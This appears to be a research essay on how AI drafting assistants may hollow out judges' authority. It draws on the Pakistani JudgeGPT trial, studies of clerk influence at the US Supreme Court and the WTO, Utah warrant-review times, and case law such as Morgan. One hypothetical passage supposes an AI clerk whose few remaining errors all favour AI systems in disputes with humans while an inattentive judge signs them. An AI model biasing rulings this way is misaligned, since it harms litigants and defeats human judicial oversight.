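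Researchers examined more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia for drug crimes, fraud and larceny in which judges saw a risk score from an AI tool. The tool's recommendation of probation or another alternative to jail made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. About 14% of offenders committed another crime when the judge and the tool agreed on an alternative to jail, compared with about 26% when the judge jailed them despite the tool's recommendation of an alternative.

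That difference doesn't prove the judges were wrong to overrule the tool. They may have recognised riskier people, or jail may have made reoffending more likely. But the judges also refused the recommended alternatives more often for Black offenders than for similar white offenders, which is harder to defend by saying they had better information.

Officials in Catalonia, Spain, use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and they depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it labels high-risk go on to reoffend. The overall rate of agreement can't show how often officials accept the bad predictions, because most assessments may concern prisoners whom everyone agrees are low-risk.

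Risk scores are also a limited guide to AI clerks. A bail judge can form an opinion from a short hearing and treat the score as one more piece of information. Disagreeing takes no extra writing and may be quicker than working out where the score came from. A draft ruling comes with the facts selected, the law found and the reasons written, so a judge who disagrees has to replace at least part of that work. Judges may therefore be much more willing to overrule a score than a draft ruling. Yet an American study from 1975 found that even in bail cases, judges who claimed to weigh many factors relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

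### Fewer mistakes, fewer corrections

Very few experiments have tested what sitting judges do with AI drafts. Kennedy's survey included some judges but gave them short pieces of advice rather than drafts, and the bail studies concern scores. The main exception is *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a field trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges that randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The most useful experiment on real authority would give judges the same case with a sound draft, a flawed draft or no draft, and would include flaws of omission. None of the studies described here did that.

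Suppose an AI clerk writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them are wrong. The judge catches 60% of the errors, correcting 30 of the faulty drafts and signing the other 20. A few years later, the clerk writes another 1,000 drafts and only 10 are wrong. But the judge has become less watchful and catches just 30% of the errors, correcting three of the faulty drafts and signing seven.

| | Earlier clerk | Better clerk |
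|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Share that the judge catches | 60% | 30% |
| Corrected | 30 | 3 |
| Signed with the error | 20 | 7 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Wrong rulings have fallen by almost two-thirds, so the people whose cases come before this court are better off. The judge now corrects three drafts instead of 30, mostly because there are fewer mistakes to correct. A judge as watchful as before would have corrected six. If the court measured only the quality of its rulings, it would see the improvement and miss that the judge had become less watchful. If it measured only how often judges change drafts, it might mistake the whole drop for a collapse in human control.

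Suppose that in both periods the judge also introduces errors into 1% of the sound drafts. With the earlier clerk, this adds about ten errors while the judge corrects 30, so the review is still worthwhile. With the better clerk, it again adds about ten, but the judge corrects only three, so the court would do better if the judge signed every draft unread. The bail judges who overruled an algorithm and did worse were in a similar position. As AI clerks improve, judges will therefore have a good reason to defer more, apart from laziness or lack of time.

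For a reserved judgeship, it also matters which cases the remaining errors affect. Seven errors scattered at random among 1,000 cases would trouble few people, but if all seven favoured AI systems in disputes with humans, they would defeat the purpose of reserving the seat for a human. A judge who had just read 990 sound drafts would have little reason to suspect those seven.

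## What changed when Pakistani judges were given an AI assistant?

Pakistani trial judges who received an AI assistant and training in how to use it kept using it for months. Districts with more of these judges closed more cases, and appeals did not rise. In about a fifth of their requests, the judges asked the tool for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision. The researchers didn't measure whether its answers changed who won, so the experiment is less informative about real authority.

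### A court system short of judges

Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82% of them in the trial courts, according to Mehmood and colleagues. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil and 30 in England and Wales. Its trial judges get little help with research or drafting. Judges in the study decided about 115 cases a month on average and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, which works out to less than 40 minutes per case.

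*Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, includes an anonymous participant's account of asking the tool for the crux of a ten-page precedent instead of reading it. This judge's caseload had not fallen below 1,000 in more than a decade. Under English guidance, judges should read the underlying documents, but a judge with that many cases may not have time to read everything even without AI.

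### How the tool finds the law

Mehmood and colleagues built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, split into short passages. When a judge types a question, the software chooses search terms, ranks the passages by keyword match, and adds the ten best to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the sources. Its hidden instructions are to cite only cases from the material supplied.

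This should prevent many invented citations, although the researchers have not reported how often the tool still hallucinates. A keyword search can also miss a precedent that describes the same problem in different words.

### Who got the tool, and who used it

All the judges volunteered, and together they made up about half of the country's trial judiciary. The researchers assigned them to three groups:

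| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

The targeted training was six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with homework. Judges practised using the tool for research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. After 40 weeks with the tool, these judges had sent an average of just over 200 prompts each, while judges who took the general course had sent fewer than 50. Longer access to the tool therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

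The random assignment was more complicated than the table suggests, because it involved two separate lotteries, which Mehmood and colleagues describe in a design document from October 2024. The first assigned 979 volunteers to get the tool and training either in early 2024 or that September. The second assigned 580 later volunteers to the three groups. Most of the trained judges therefore could not have been assigned to the group without access, and they had also signed up earlier, perhaps because they were keener. Across the whole study, targeted training raised the share of judges who reported using generative AI at least weekly by 13 percentage points. When the researchers counted only the trained judges from the second lottery, the increase was about eight points and no longer statistically significant.

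About 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT who answered the follow-up survey said they used generative AI at least weekly. Pakistani courts had already experimented with public chatbots, including in a juvenile bail matter in 2023, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026). The experiment therefore compares a purpose-built tool with whatever tools judges found for themselves, and it may understate the effect of introducing AI to a court that has none.

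In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Pakistan endorsed AI for judges on the condition that it support rather than replace them, according to the Islamabad research institute IPRI (2025). The ruling mentioned that around 1,500 district judges had reportedly used JudgeGPT, according to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*. Usage records for that month list 1,326 accounts, 692 of them active. By May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 accounts were active. Some judges may have moved to newer chatbots, where the researchers can't see their questions.

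### More cases closed, and no rise in appeals

Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. They calculated what share of each district's judges had received the tool and training in March 2024, then checked whether districts with a higher share closed more cases that year, relative to their own past and to the national trend. They estimate that a district that went from no trained judges to all trained judges would close 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district the share was about 20%, which implies about 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's yearly total.

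David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that he found the 6.3% gain credible, but it is less certain than the figures on use. It rests on the first 487 judges and a single year of results. The lottery decided which volunteers got the tool early, but not how many judges in each district volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have had other reasons to speed up. The year was also unusual because case closures across Pakistan rose by 50%, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million. The researchers found no clear sign that the districts were already diverging before 2024, which supports the estimate but doesn't rule out other local changes that year.

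The implied gain per judge is also surprisingly large. With about 20 judges in an average district, 9,239 extra cases a year comes to 38.5 per judge per month, a third more than before. Over 40 weeks, that would be about 350 extra cases per judge, from just over 200 prompts. It is hard to believe that the tool's answers alone account for more than one extra case per prompt, though a judge could reuse one good template in many cases, and the course may have taught better working habits.

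The researchers also estimate that each dollar spent running JudgeGPT saves about $38.50, assuming that eight judges with the tool could do the work of ten without it. Nobody observed a court cutting its staff, and the calculation leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the tool.

Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 closed cases. In a district with median exposure, the estimated fall was less than 0.2 per 1,000, which is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement. The result is still mildly reassuring, because appeals might have risen if judges were closing cases carelessly. Reversal rates in higher courts would be a better measure, but they may take years to collect. Neither measure would show whether the judge or the AI made the decision.

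### Were the written rulings any better?

The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges had written before and after the intervention, and ran some of them through a commercial detector of AI-generated text. The detector attributed about 15% of the text to AI in the group without JudgeGPT, and an estimated 8.5 percentage points more among judges who had used the tool after targeted training. This suggests some use of the tool in drafting, although a stricter statistical test could not rule out zero effect. The opinions did not become noticeably longer or harder to read. The researchers found no change in gender or religious bias, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

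Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, assessed quality by comparing earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for judges without access. The difference was only marginally significant. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers then rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

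This is decent evidence about how the opinions read, but the lawyers received only the texts. They could judge the clarity and reasoning, but not whether an opinion had left out important testimony. The judges had also submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course and may have chosen their better work. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology in Australia, objected more broadly, telling IEEE Spectrum that the courts were deciding more cases faster but that it wasn't clear the quality of justice had improved.

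### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are the most useful part of the study for understanding authority. Mehmood and colleagues had an AI model sort the judges' requests by what the judge seemed to want:

| What the judge wanted | Share of requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | Nearly 60% | Must a plaintiff appear in person to file a family case? |
| Help carrying out something already settled | About 20% | Simplify this judgment for the parties |
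| Substantive work with little input from the judge | About 20% | Should the accused in this smuggling case get bail? |

In another request, a judge described two brothers fighting over a business after their father's death. One claimed that their father had owned it, and the other claimed to have set it up himself. The judge then asked the assistant "what should be the fate of case?", which was the question the brothers had come to court for a judge to answer.

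Delegation made up 18% of a judge's conversations on average, but 12.5% or less for half of the judges. A minority therefore delegated much more than the rest.

These figures are rough. The model sorted the requests using only what the judges typed, not the tool's replies. A judge who asks about bail may already have a firm view and want to test it, or may read the answer and reject it. According to the trial registration, the logs also include classwork and homework, so some of the cases may have been exercises.

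Requests for information are not always harmless either. If a case depends on whether the plaintiff had to appear in person, the tool's answer to that general question may decide it. The researchers would count this as a request for information, although the judge might be relying on the tool for the case's only difficult point.

Targeted training changed how judges used the AI assistant. Compared with judges who had the tool but took only the general course, trained judges used it more to improve and summarise text, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. They also more often told it to carry out a decision they had already made. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* interprets this as judges deciding first and then using AI to write up their reasons. If they really had decided first, this would leave them with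 more authority than asking the AI for a decision.

According to IEEE Spectrum, training also reduced the share of requests that delegated too much. But it appears to have increased the number of times judges asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work, because trained judges sent far more requests. They sent 212 prompts each, and a fifth of those, or about 42, delegated such work. Judges with only the general course sent about 25 prompts each in total, so they would have delegated less often even if they had done so in every prompt.

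### Did the judges keep the decision?

Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, and that the final legal judgment stayed with them. The delegated fifth makes this conclusion less secure but doesn't refute it. The final choice was always formally the judges' because they could reject the tool's answer, but the logs can't show how often they did so.

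The judges' limited use of the tool is the strongest support for the researchers' conclusion. In 40 weeks, an average judge would decide more than 1,000 cases and send about 200 prompts, about 40 of which would ask the tool to do substantive work. Even if each of those 40 concerned a different case, they would affect about 4% of the judge's decisions. Most judges were therefore still deciding most of their cases without asking the tool what to do. A few judges could still have delegated constantly, and the experiment can't show what happens when an AI clerk drafts every ruling.

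Measuring the tool's influence would have required looking at case outcomes. When Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial, they planned to do some of this, hoping to track how often plaintiffs and defendants won and to match the text of rulings with the chatbot's output for each judge. The 2026 paper reports neither. By November 2024, they had also dropped case closures from the outcomes listed in their summary in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, though closures later became the paper's main result.

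If judges with JudgeGPT began granting bail more often than similar judges without it, and the tool tended to recommend bail, that would be good evidence that it was influencing decisions, for better or worse. If the rates stayed the same, the tool could still have changed individual decisions in both directions, so researchers would also need to compare its answers with the rulings in the same cases. They would also need to know what each judge thought before consulting the tool, because an answer that matches the ruling might only reflect the judge's existing view.

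The productivity figures come from the first nine months with GPT-4 models, which predate today's reasoning systems. The researchers have since updated both the model and the library. Newer models should produce larger gains, according to The Decoder. They would also give judges better reasons to delegate, although laboratory studies suggest that people don't reliably catch the errors that remain.

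## How much power do human clerks hold over the judges they serve?

Human clerks appear to influence US Supreme Court justices' votes slightly, and more in close or important cases. The permanent staff of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had much more power over its rulings, because they stay longer than the people they serve, often know more law and write the first drafts. Judges have relied on human assistants for about a century, and that history gives some idea of what to expect from AI clerks.

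### One memo for seven justices

The Supreme Court receives about 7,000 petitions a year asking it to hear cases, according to ABA Journal's *Gorsuch, like Alito, will not join cert pool*, and it accepts very few. Before 1972, each justice's staff reviewed the petitions separately. Since then, most justices have pooled their clerks, as SCOTUSblog explains. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo to all the justices in the pool, recommending that the court hear the case or refuse it. Any justice can put a case on a list for discussion, and four must vote to hear it. If no justice lists a case, the court refuses the petition without discussion.

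Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch stay out of the pool, so their own clerks review all the petitions. According to SCOTUSblog, Gorsuch wrote pool memos at 26 as a clerk to Justice Anthony Kennedy, when only one justice was outside the pool. He declined to take part when he joined the court in 2017. A New York Times report, *Gorsuch, in Sign of Independence, Is Out of Supreme Court’s Clerical Pool*, also described this as a sign of his work ethic. A justice outside the pool gives each petition a second reading. Because one justice is enough to put a case up for discussion, that reading can get a petition discussed even if the pool memo understated its merits.

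The pool saves clerks a lot of work. Each justice may hire four clerks and the chief justice five, SCOTUSblog reports, so the seven justices in the pool have up to 29 clerks between them. Each of those clerks writes about 240 memos a year, while a clerk for Alito or Gorsuch, who are outside the pool, covers about 1,750 petitions. A pool clerk can therefore read each petition more carefully. But for a justice with four clerks, about six in seven pool memos come from clerks whom other justices chose, perhaps for their different views.

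It is hard to measure how much the memos affect which cases the court hears. If a justice nearly always follows them, that may only mean that most petitions are obviously weak. Black and Boyd, in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, pointed out that earlier studies had not controlled for the reasons a justice might have voted the same way without the clerk. They used Justice Harry Blackmun's private papers to account for how he was already inclined to vote. Few judges leave such records, and the researchers in Pakistan had none.

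### Do clerks change votes?

William Rehnquist, who clerked at the Supreme Court and later became chief justice, didn't think clerks decided its cases. He found it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent lawyer would abandon his own views "because a stripling clerk just graduated from law school tells him to". But he thought clerks could have some influence through the work justices delegated to them, such as summarising the parties' arguments.

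In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) tested whether clerks' politics affect justices' votes. They matched the names of everyone who clerked at the court over about 50 years to records of political donations. About 72% had donated, and the researchers scored each donor from very liberal to very conservative based on the candidates they supported. They then compared these scores with 66,209 votes that justices cast between 1960 and 2009, which other scholars had already classified as liberal or conservative.

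Conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks, which makes it hard to tell whether clerks influence votes. A justice who moves to the left over the years may hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes without the clerks having caused the change. Bonica and colleagues addressed this problem by using the delay between a clerk's job offer and first day. Former clerks who answered their survey had received their offers an average of ten months before starting work, so a year's clerks mostly reflect the justice's views from the year before. The researchers checked whether a change in the clerks' politics from one year to the next coincided with a change in the justice's votes.

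Clerks' politics did affect how justices voted, but only slightly. In a year with their most conservative clerks, justices would cast about 4% more conservative votes than in a year with their most liberal ones. Slightly under half of all votes were conservative, so this amounts to about two extra conservative votes in every hundred. Clerks' politics were linked to a justice's votes only in the year they worked for that justice, as expected if the clerks influenced the votes.

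The effect was much larger in the most important cases. By the same comparison, the difference was 17% in cases that made the front page of the New York Times, 22% in cases that experts considered legally significant, and 12% in cases that closely divided the court. The researchers found almost no effect in other cases.

Bonica and colleagues interpret this as persuasion. The clerks' politics showed up in the cases where the justices were paying attention and the clerks had most reason to argue with them. If justices were just handing cases over to their clerks, they would presumably hand over the dull ones, and the clerks' politics would show up there. A justice who hears a good argument and changes sides has kept real authority, even if a different clerk would have made a different argument.

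This is good evidence about political influence, but it leaves out other kinds. A clerk might determine the result of a minor tax case for reasons unrelated to being liberal or conservative, and this method would miss it. So the lack of an effect in minor cases doesn't show that the justices decided them alone. The estimate may also be too low, because more than a quarter of clerks never donated. The researchers' simulation suggests that the true effect could be about twice as large if those clerks resembled the others.

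Peppers and Zorn had earlier estimated a larger effect in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2008). Using the party loyalties of 532 former clerks, they estimated that clerks' politics affected votes about a third as much as the justices' own. But Bonica and colleagues argue that this method could mistake a justice's gradual change of mind for the influence of clerks.

Bonica and colleagues recount that in 1963 Richard Posner, later a well-known judge, was clerking for Justice William Brennan. The justices had agreed on the result of *Sanders v. United States*, but Posner apparently misunderstood his instructions and wrote an opinion that reached the opposite result. Brennan and his colleagues found it convincing enough to change their votes.

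This comes close to a real version of the test for hollowing, in which a judge receives a draft with the opposite result and signs it. The draft did determine the outcome, but the justices had already discussed the case and taken a position, so unlike a judge who starts with the draft, they could compare Posner's reasoning with their own.

### Whose style is it?

Some early Supreme Court clerks were more like typists and ran personal errands, and the justices did not all give their clerks substantive legal work until around the 1940s. Clerks now often write the first drafts of opinions. The political scientists Artemus Ward and David Weiden argue that clerks have become "a permanent bureaucracy of influential legal decision makers", according to The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court*.

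Several researchers have looked for signs of clerks' writing in the wording of opinions. Bonica and colleagues describe a measure that Rosenthal and Yoon developed in 2011, which tracks how much a justice's writing style varies from year to year. The style should stay much the same if the justice writes alone, but vary more if the justice leaves the writing to clerks, because new clerks arrive every summer.

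But style shows only who chose the words of an opinion, and the justice may have already chosen the result. Bonica and colleagues tested whether justices with more variable styles were also more influenced by their clerks' politics. They found a positive association, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

The measure would also fail with an AI clerk, such as Learned Hand, that imitates the judge's style. If the imitation is good, the style of the judge's opinions may become more consistent as the tool writes more of them. A researcher using Rosenthal and Yoon's measure would then conclude that the judge was relying less on help.

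### The permanent staff of the WTO

When one country accuses another of breaking WTO rules, a panel of three people decides the case. Many are trade diplomats with little legal training, and they do the work part-time. A standing Appellate Body used to hear appeals, but it stopped functioning at the end of 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Lawyers from the Secretariat, the WTO's permanent staff in Geneva, help with the cases.

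*Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?*, by Pauwelyn and Pelc, describes how World Trade Organization staff do much more than assist the panelists who rule on trade disputes. Before the panelists meet to discuss a case, the staff send them an "issues paper" that summarises the arguments, identifies the questions to decide and points to the relevant rules and earlier rulings. The countries involved never see it. The staff also draft questions for the hearing, take an active part in the private deliberations and usually write the first draft of the ruling. An official note for panelists allows 34.5 days of work for a whole case, including three to five days to review drafts, but doesn't mention writing them, although rulings commonly run to hundreds of pages.

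At the WTO, the usual relationship between judge and clerk is partly reversed. Staff propose the names of possible panelists. When the countries in a dispute can't agree on a panel, as happens in more than two-thirds of disputes, the head of the WTO appoints one in close consultation with senior staff lawyers. Staff also approve panelists' claims for extra days of paid work, so a panelist who hopes for another appointment has a reason not to annoy them. Neither panelists nor members of the Appellate Body could choose or fire the lawyers who worked for them.

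Governments created this arrangement deliberately. In 1981, a panel under the WTO's predecessor made plain errors of law in a dispute over Spain's treatment of imported soybean oil. The member countries rejected the ruling and soon gave the Secretariat the job of helping panels with legal questions. They wanted diplomats to keep deciding the cases, but with lawyers to help them avoid embarrassing mistakes. Some of the staff's influence therefore comes from justified deference. A diplomat who has never studied trade law is probably right to listen to someone who has practised it for 20 years.

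The staff's role grew beyond what governments had planned. The original legal office had three lawyers. The three legal divisions had 37 staff by the end of 1999 and 90 by the end of 2018, although the number of new cases had stayed fairly stable. The staff's role also grew at the Appellate Body, where members at first did most of the drafting and staff sat behind them during deliberations. Under pressure from a 90-day deadline, members began to ask for issues papers and hand over the drafting, and the staff moved to the main table. Members could serve for at most eight years, while some of the staff had been there since the beginning.

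As rulings cited earlier rulings more often, new members depended more on whoever remembered those cases. Thomas Graham, a former chair of the Appellate Body, said in his farewell speech that this had empowered the staff and made it less important "to think anew". In December 2019 the chair called for the staff director to resign, complaining that the director, who had held the post since 2006, tried to steer members toward rulings that matched his own views. Pauwelyn and Pelc write that nobody had both the authority and the willingness to act on complaints about him.

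### Does writing the ruling mean deciding it?

In *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, Pauwelyn and Pelc used two kinds of software analysis of writing style to check who wrote the panel reports. They concluded that staff appear to have written most of the text, especially in the disputes with the widest consequences. Such comparisons depend on knowing who worked on each case, and the WTO stopped publishing the names of panel staff in about 2004. Damien Charlotin, who now keeps the database of AI hallucination cases, had earlier tried a method that didn't require the names. He tested whether the rulings most alike in style came from the same panelists, and he too found that panelists seemed to have little effect on the writing.

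*Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, a published reply, objects that this kind of analysis measures style rather than substance. It can't show what the panelists and staff discussed, or whose ideas the ruling contains. The objection is fair, because three panelists could decide every point, tell a staff lawyer their reasons, and leave no trace of their own style in the ruling.

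Yet the wording of a ruling matters even when someone else has decided who wins. Pauwelyn and Pelc give the example of "calibration", a requirement that tribunals now apply under one of the WTO's treaties. The word appears nowhere in the treaties. Someone introduced it while drafting a ruling, and later tribunals have applied it as if it were a rule, so the drafter affected many other cases. A judge who decides the result and lets an AI clerk write the reasons could give away the same kind of power, particularly on a supreme court, whose reasons bind other courts.

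Disputes over who wrote a decision can also end up in court. Russia, for example, challenged the Yukos arbitration award partly over the role of the tribunal's assistant.

### Germany's "third senate"

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court falls somewhere between the WTO and the US Supreme Court. It has two senates of eight judges each, and German lawyers nickname the judges' research associates the "third senate". The associates are usually experienced lawyers, many of them judges on loan from other courts, and typically stay for several years. They write detailed opinions on incoming cases, propose results and draft decisions.

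Critics worry that associates nobody elected to the court are deciding its less prominent cases, which are the great majority. The court's defenders can answer that each judge chooses their own associates, and that a three-judge panel must be unanimous to dispose of a constitutional complaint. Unanimity is a real safeguard if the other two judges study the case themselves, but if they read only the associate's draft, three signatures may provide little more protection than one. The nickname shows that lawyers suspect the associates of having power, but it doesn't measure that power.

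### Three minutes for a search warrant

Judges also approve documents written by people who don't work for them. A police officer in Utah who wants to search a home or take a blood sample fills in a template on the state's electronic system. The judge on duty reads the application and either denies it with a reason or approves it and sends back a warrant that is already mostly filled in.

The system records when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides, which allowed de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, to measure the time spent on 33,465 applications from 2017 to early 2020:

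| | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved at the first attempt | Over 93% |
| Approved eventually | 98% |
| Median time for all reviews | 3 minutes 3 seconds |
| Median time to approve | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Median time to deny | 6 minutes 54 seconds |
| Fastest tenth of approvals | 57 seconds or less |

Judges spent hardly any more time on longer applications than on shorter ones. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. Drink-driving cases, which are nearly identical and urgent, explain little of the speed, though some judges told the researchers they did. Leaving those cases out raised the median time to approve by only 21 seconds.

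A high approval rate doesn't prove that judges rubber-stamp applications, because officers know roughly what judges require, prosecutors check some applications first, and the legal standard is fairly low. The researchers couldn't say what share of applications deserved approval, but they read a random sample of approved ones and found some that were unconstitutionally vague or contained important errors the judge had missed. Within the same district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve applications than others, so the paperwork alone didn't determine the result.

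Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, although in principle they should be quicker, because a judge can stop reading once one requirement is missing but must check all of them to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Some of the extra time must also come from writing the reason for a denial. Either way, approving an application takes less effort than denying it, just as approving a finished draft ruling takes less effort than rejecting it.

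Judges reviewed warrants quickly before software, too. In 1985, researchers who had watched 84 warrant proceedings reported a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds. The Utah judges were also busy, since a week on duty might include arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions as well as searches, sometimes late at night. The person being searched doesn't know about the application, so nobody argues the other side. A police officer is also less neutral than a clerk should be, which gives the judge more reason to read carefully. If judges normally take three minutes despite that, they may well be quicker with drafts from an assistant they trust.

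### The powers that judges have over their clerks

The usual reply to fears about clerks' power is that judges choose their clerks, instruct them and can dismiss them. Supreme Court clerks also leave after a year, before they can build up much power, and know far less law than the justices. This reply is strong because staff gained the most power at the WTO, where adjudicators had almost none of these controls over them.

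Justice Antonin Scalia often hired a liberal clerk to argue against him, and Kennedy at times had conservative lawyers and judges screen his applicants. Both practices suggest that the justices thought clerks could affect their decisions. The small effect that Bonica and colleagues measured occurred even among clerks the justices had picked, so choosing clerks limits their influence but doesn't remove it.

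Another advantage of annual turnover is that clerks' influence should partly cancel out, since a justice who serves for 25 years has about 100 clerks with different opinions and blind spots. An assistant who stayed that long could push in the same direction the whole time.

An AI clerk meets most of the conditions under which staff gained power:

| Condition | Supreme Court clerk | WTO staff | AI clerk |
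|---|---|---|---|
| Writes for many judges | Only in the pool | Yes | Yes, if the court shares one tool |
| Stays for years | No | Yes | The product may, though its models change |
| Knows more law than the judge | Rarely | Often | Often, outside the judge's own field |
| Writes the first draft | Often | Usually | Whenever the judge asks |
| Works under time pressure | Yes | Yes | No, but the judge does |
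| Chosen by the judge | Yes, except in the pool | No | Usually chosen by the court |

For a judgeship reserved for humans, the factor that matters most may be how much the judge knows compared with the clerk. An American judge today usually knows more law than a clerk just out of law school. A human judge in a society run largely by AI systems might be more like a trade diplomat on a WTO panel, who holds the office because governments want a diplomat to decide the case but who needs the staff to explain it.

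Judges have more control over an AI clerk than over a human one in one respect. They can give it detailed instructions, reject its work ten times in an afternoon and demand an argument for the other side without hurting anyone's feelings or career. WTO panelists couldn't treat their staff that way. An AI clerk also has no say over a judge's pay or reappointment, unless a court gives it one.

Turnover offers less protection when the clerk is an AI. The company behind it may replace the model several times a year, so the clerk's views can change as abruptly as when a new law graduate arrives. But the judge doesn't interview the new model, and every judge who uses the tool gets the same one. In Los Angeles the court signed the contract, and a judge who dislikes the product can't choose another.

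A judge can still refuse to use the tool, which is a real power as long as someone else can do the work. One state judge told the Thomson Reuters Institute that AI tools had taken over from an unfunded law clerk. Without the tools, that judge would have to do the clerk's work alone, and a judge with a thousand pending cases might not be able to keep up.

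## When does relying on another's draft make a ruling invalid?

Courts almost never annul a ruling just because somebody else wrote it. The losing side has to show that the judge didn't really decide the case, and courts generally refuse to question judges about how they reached a decision. AI has changed this very little so far. When courts have intervened, they had visible evidence, such as invented authorities central to the reasoning or a draft conviction on file before the trial ended. A judge who reads every AI draft, agrees with it and signs it would leave no such evidence.

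### A duty to hear that nobody can check

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture lowered the maximum fees that agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony and an acting secretary had heard the arguments. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, claiming that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their written arguments, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. According to the order, the decision followed "careful consideration of the entire record".

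The trial court refused to consider this claim, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in an opinion lawyers still quote for the sentence "The one who decides must hear." The justices meant "hear" loosely, since arguments could be written and assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence. But the official who made the decision had to "consider and appraise" that evidence personally. The ruling didn't directly govern courts, because it concerned a law that required a full hearing before an official, but the justices called the official's duty "akin to that of a judge".

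The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that it didn't matter who had read the evidence as long as the evidence supported the order. Courts give weight to an official's findings because they assume that the official weighed the evidence, so a defensible result can't make up for skipping that work. The justices also refused to treat the order's statement about careful consideration as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the law by "mere assertion". A judge who signs an AI draft containing a stock sentence about having reviewed the file makes the same kind of assertion.

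The dispute went back to the U.S. Supreme Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the order void because the agencies had not received the full hearing the law required. The government's lawyers in the case had prepared the findings and discussed them privately with the Secretary, and the agencies never had a proper chance to answer.

The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and this time the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length in the witness box about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The printed record ran to 1,340 pages, with thousands more pages of exhibits. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that he had handled the record much as judges handle large files, but held that the lawyers should not have been allowed to ask him these questions. The Court wrote that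 questioning a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility".

Without this rule, every losing party could demand a second trial about how the judge reached the decision, and judges might avoid frank conversations with their clerks. But together the 1936 and 1941 rulings make the duty to consider the evidence very hard to enforce, because the losing side can't question the one person who knows whether the decision-maker fulfilled it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed courts to question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. This exception helps only a party who already has most of the proof. Everyone else has to rely on the text of the ruling, the dates, the documents in the file and whatever the judge chooses to admit.

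### Copying the winner's draft

Appeal courts have faced this question most often when judges copied from one side's lawyers. Three well-known cases, from the United States, Canada and England, ended in much the same way.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a North Carolina city after it hired a man as its recreation director. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyer to write detailed findings. The city objected to the draft, and the judge let it respond. The US Supreme Court disapproved of judges adopting a winner's findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the judge's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. It saw no reason to doubt that this judge had reached his own conclusions, because he had decided the case and set the framework for the findings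 before the lawyer drafted them, and his final version differed considerably from the draft.

In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, a Canadian case about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth, the trial judge copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's written arguments. The provincial appeal court set the judgment aside, but in 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not make it invalid. The law presumes that judges do their job with integrity and impartiality. Overcoming that presumption takes strong evidence that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The Supreme Court did overturn several of his findings, but for ordinary legal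 errors.

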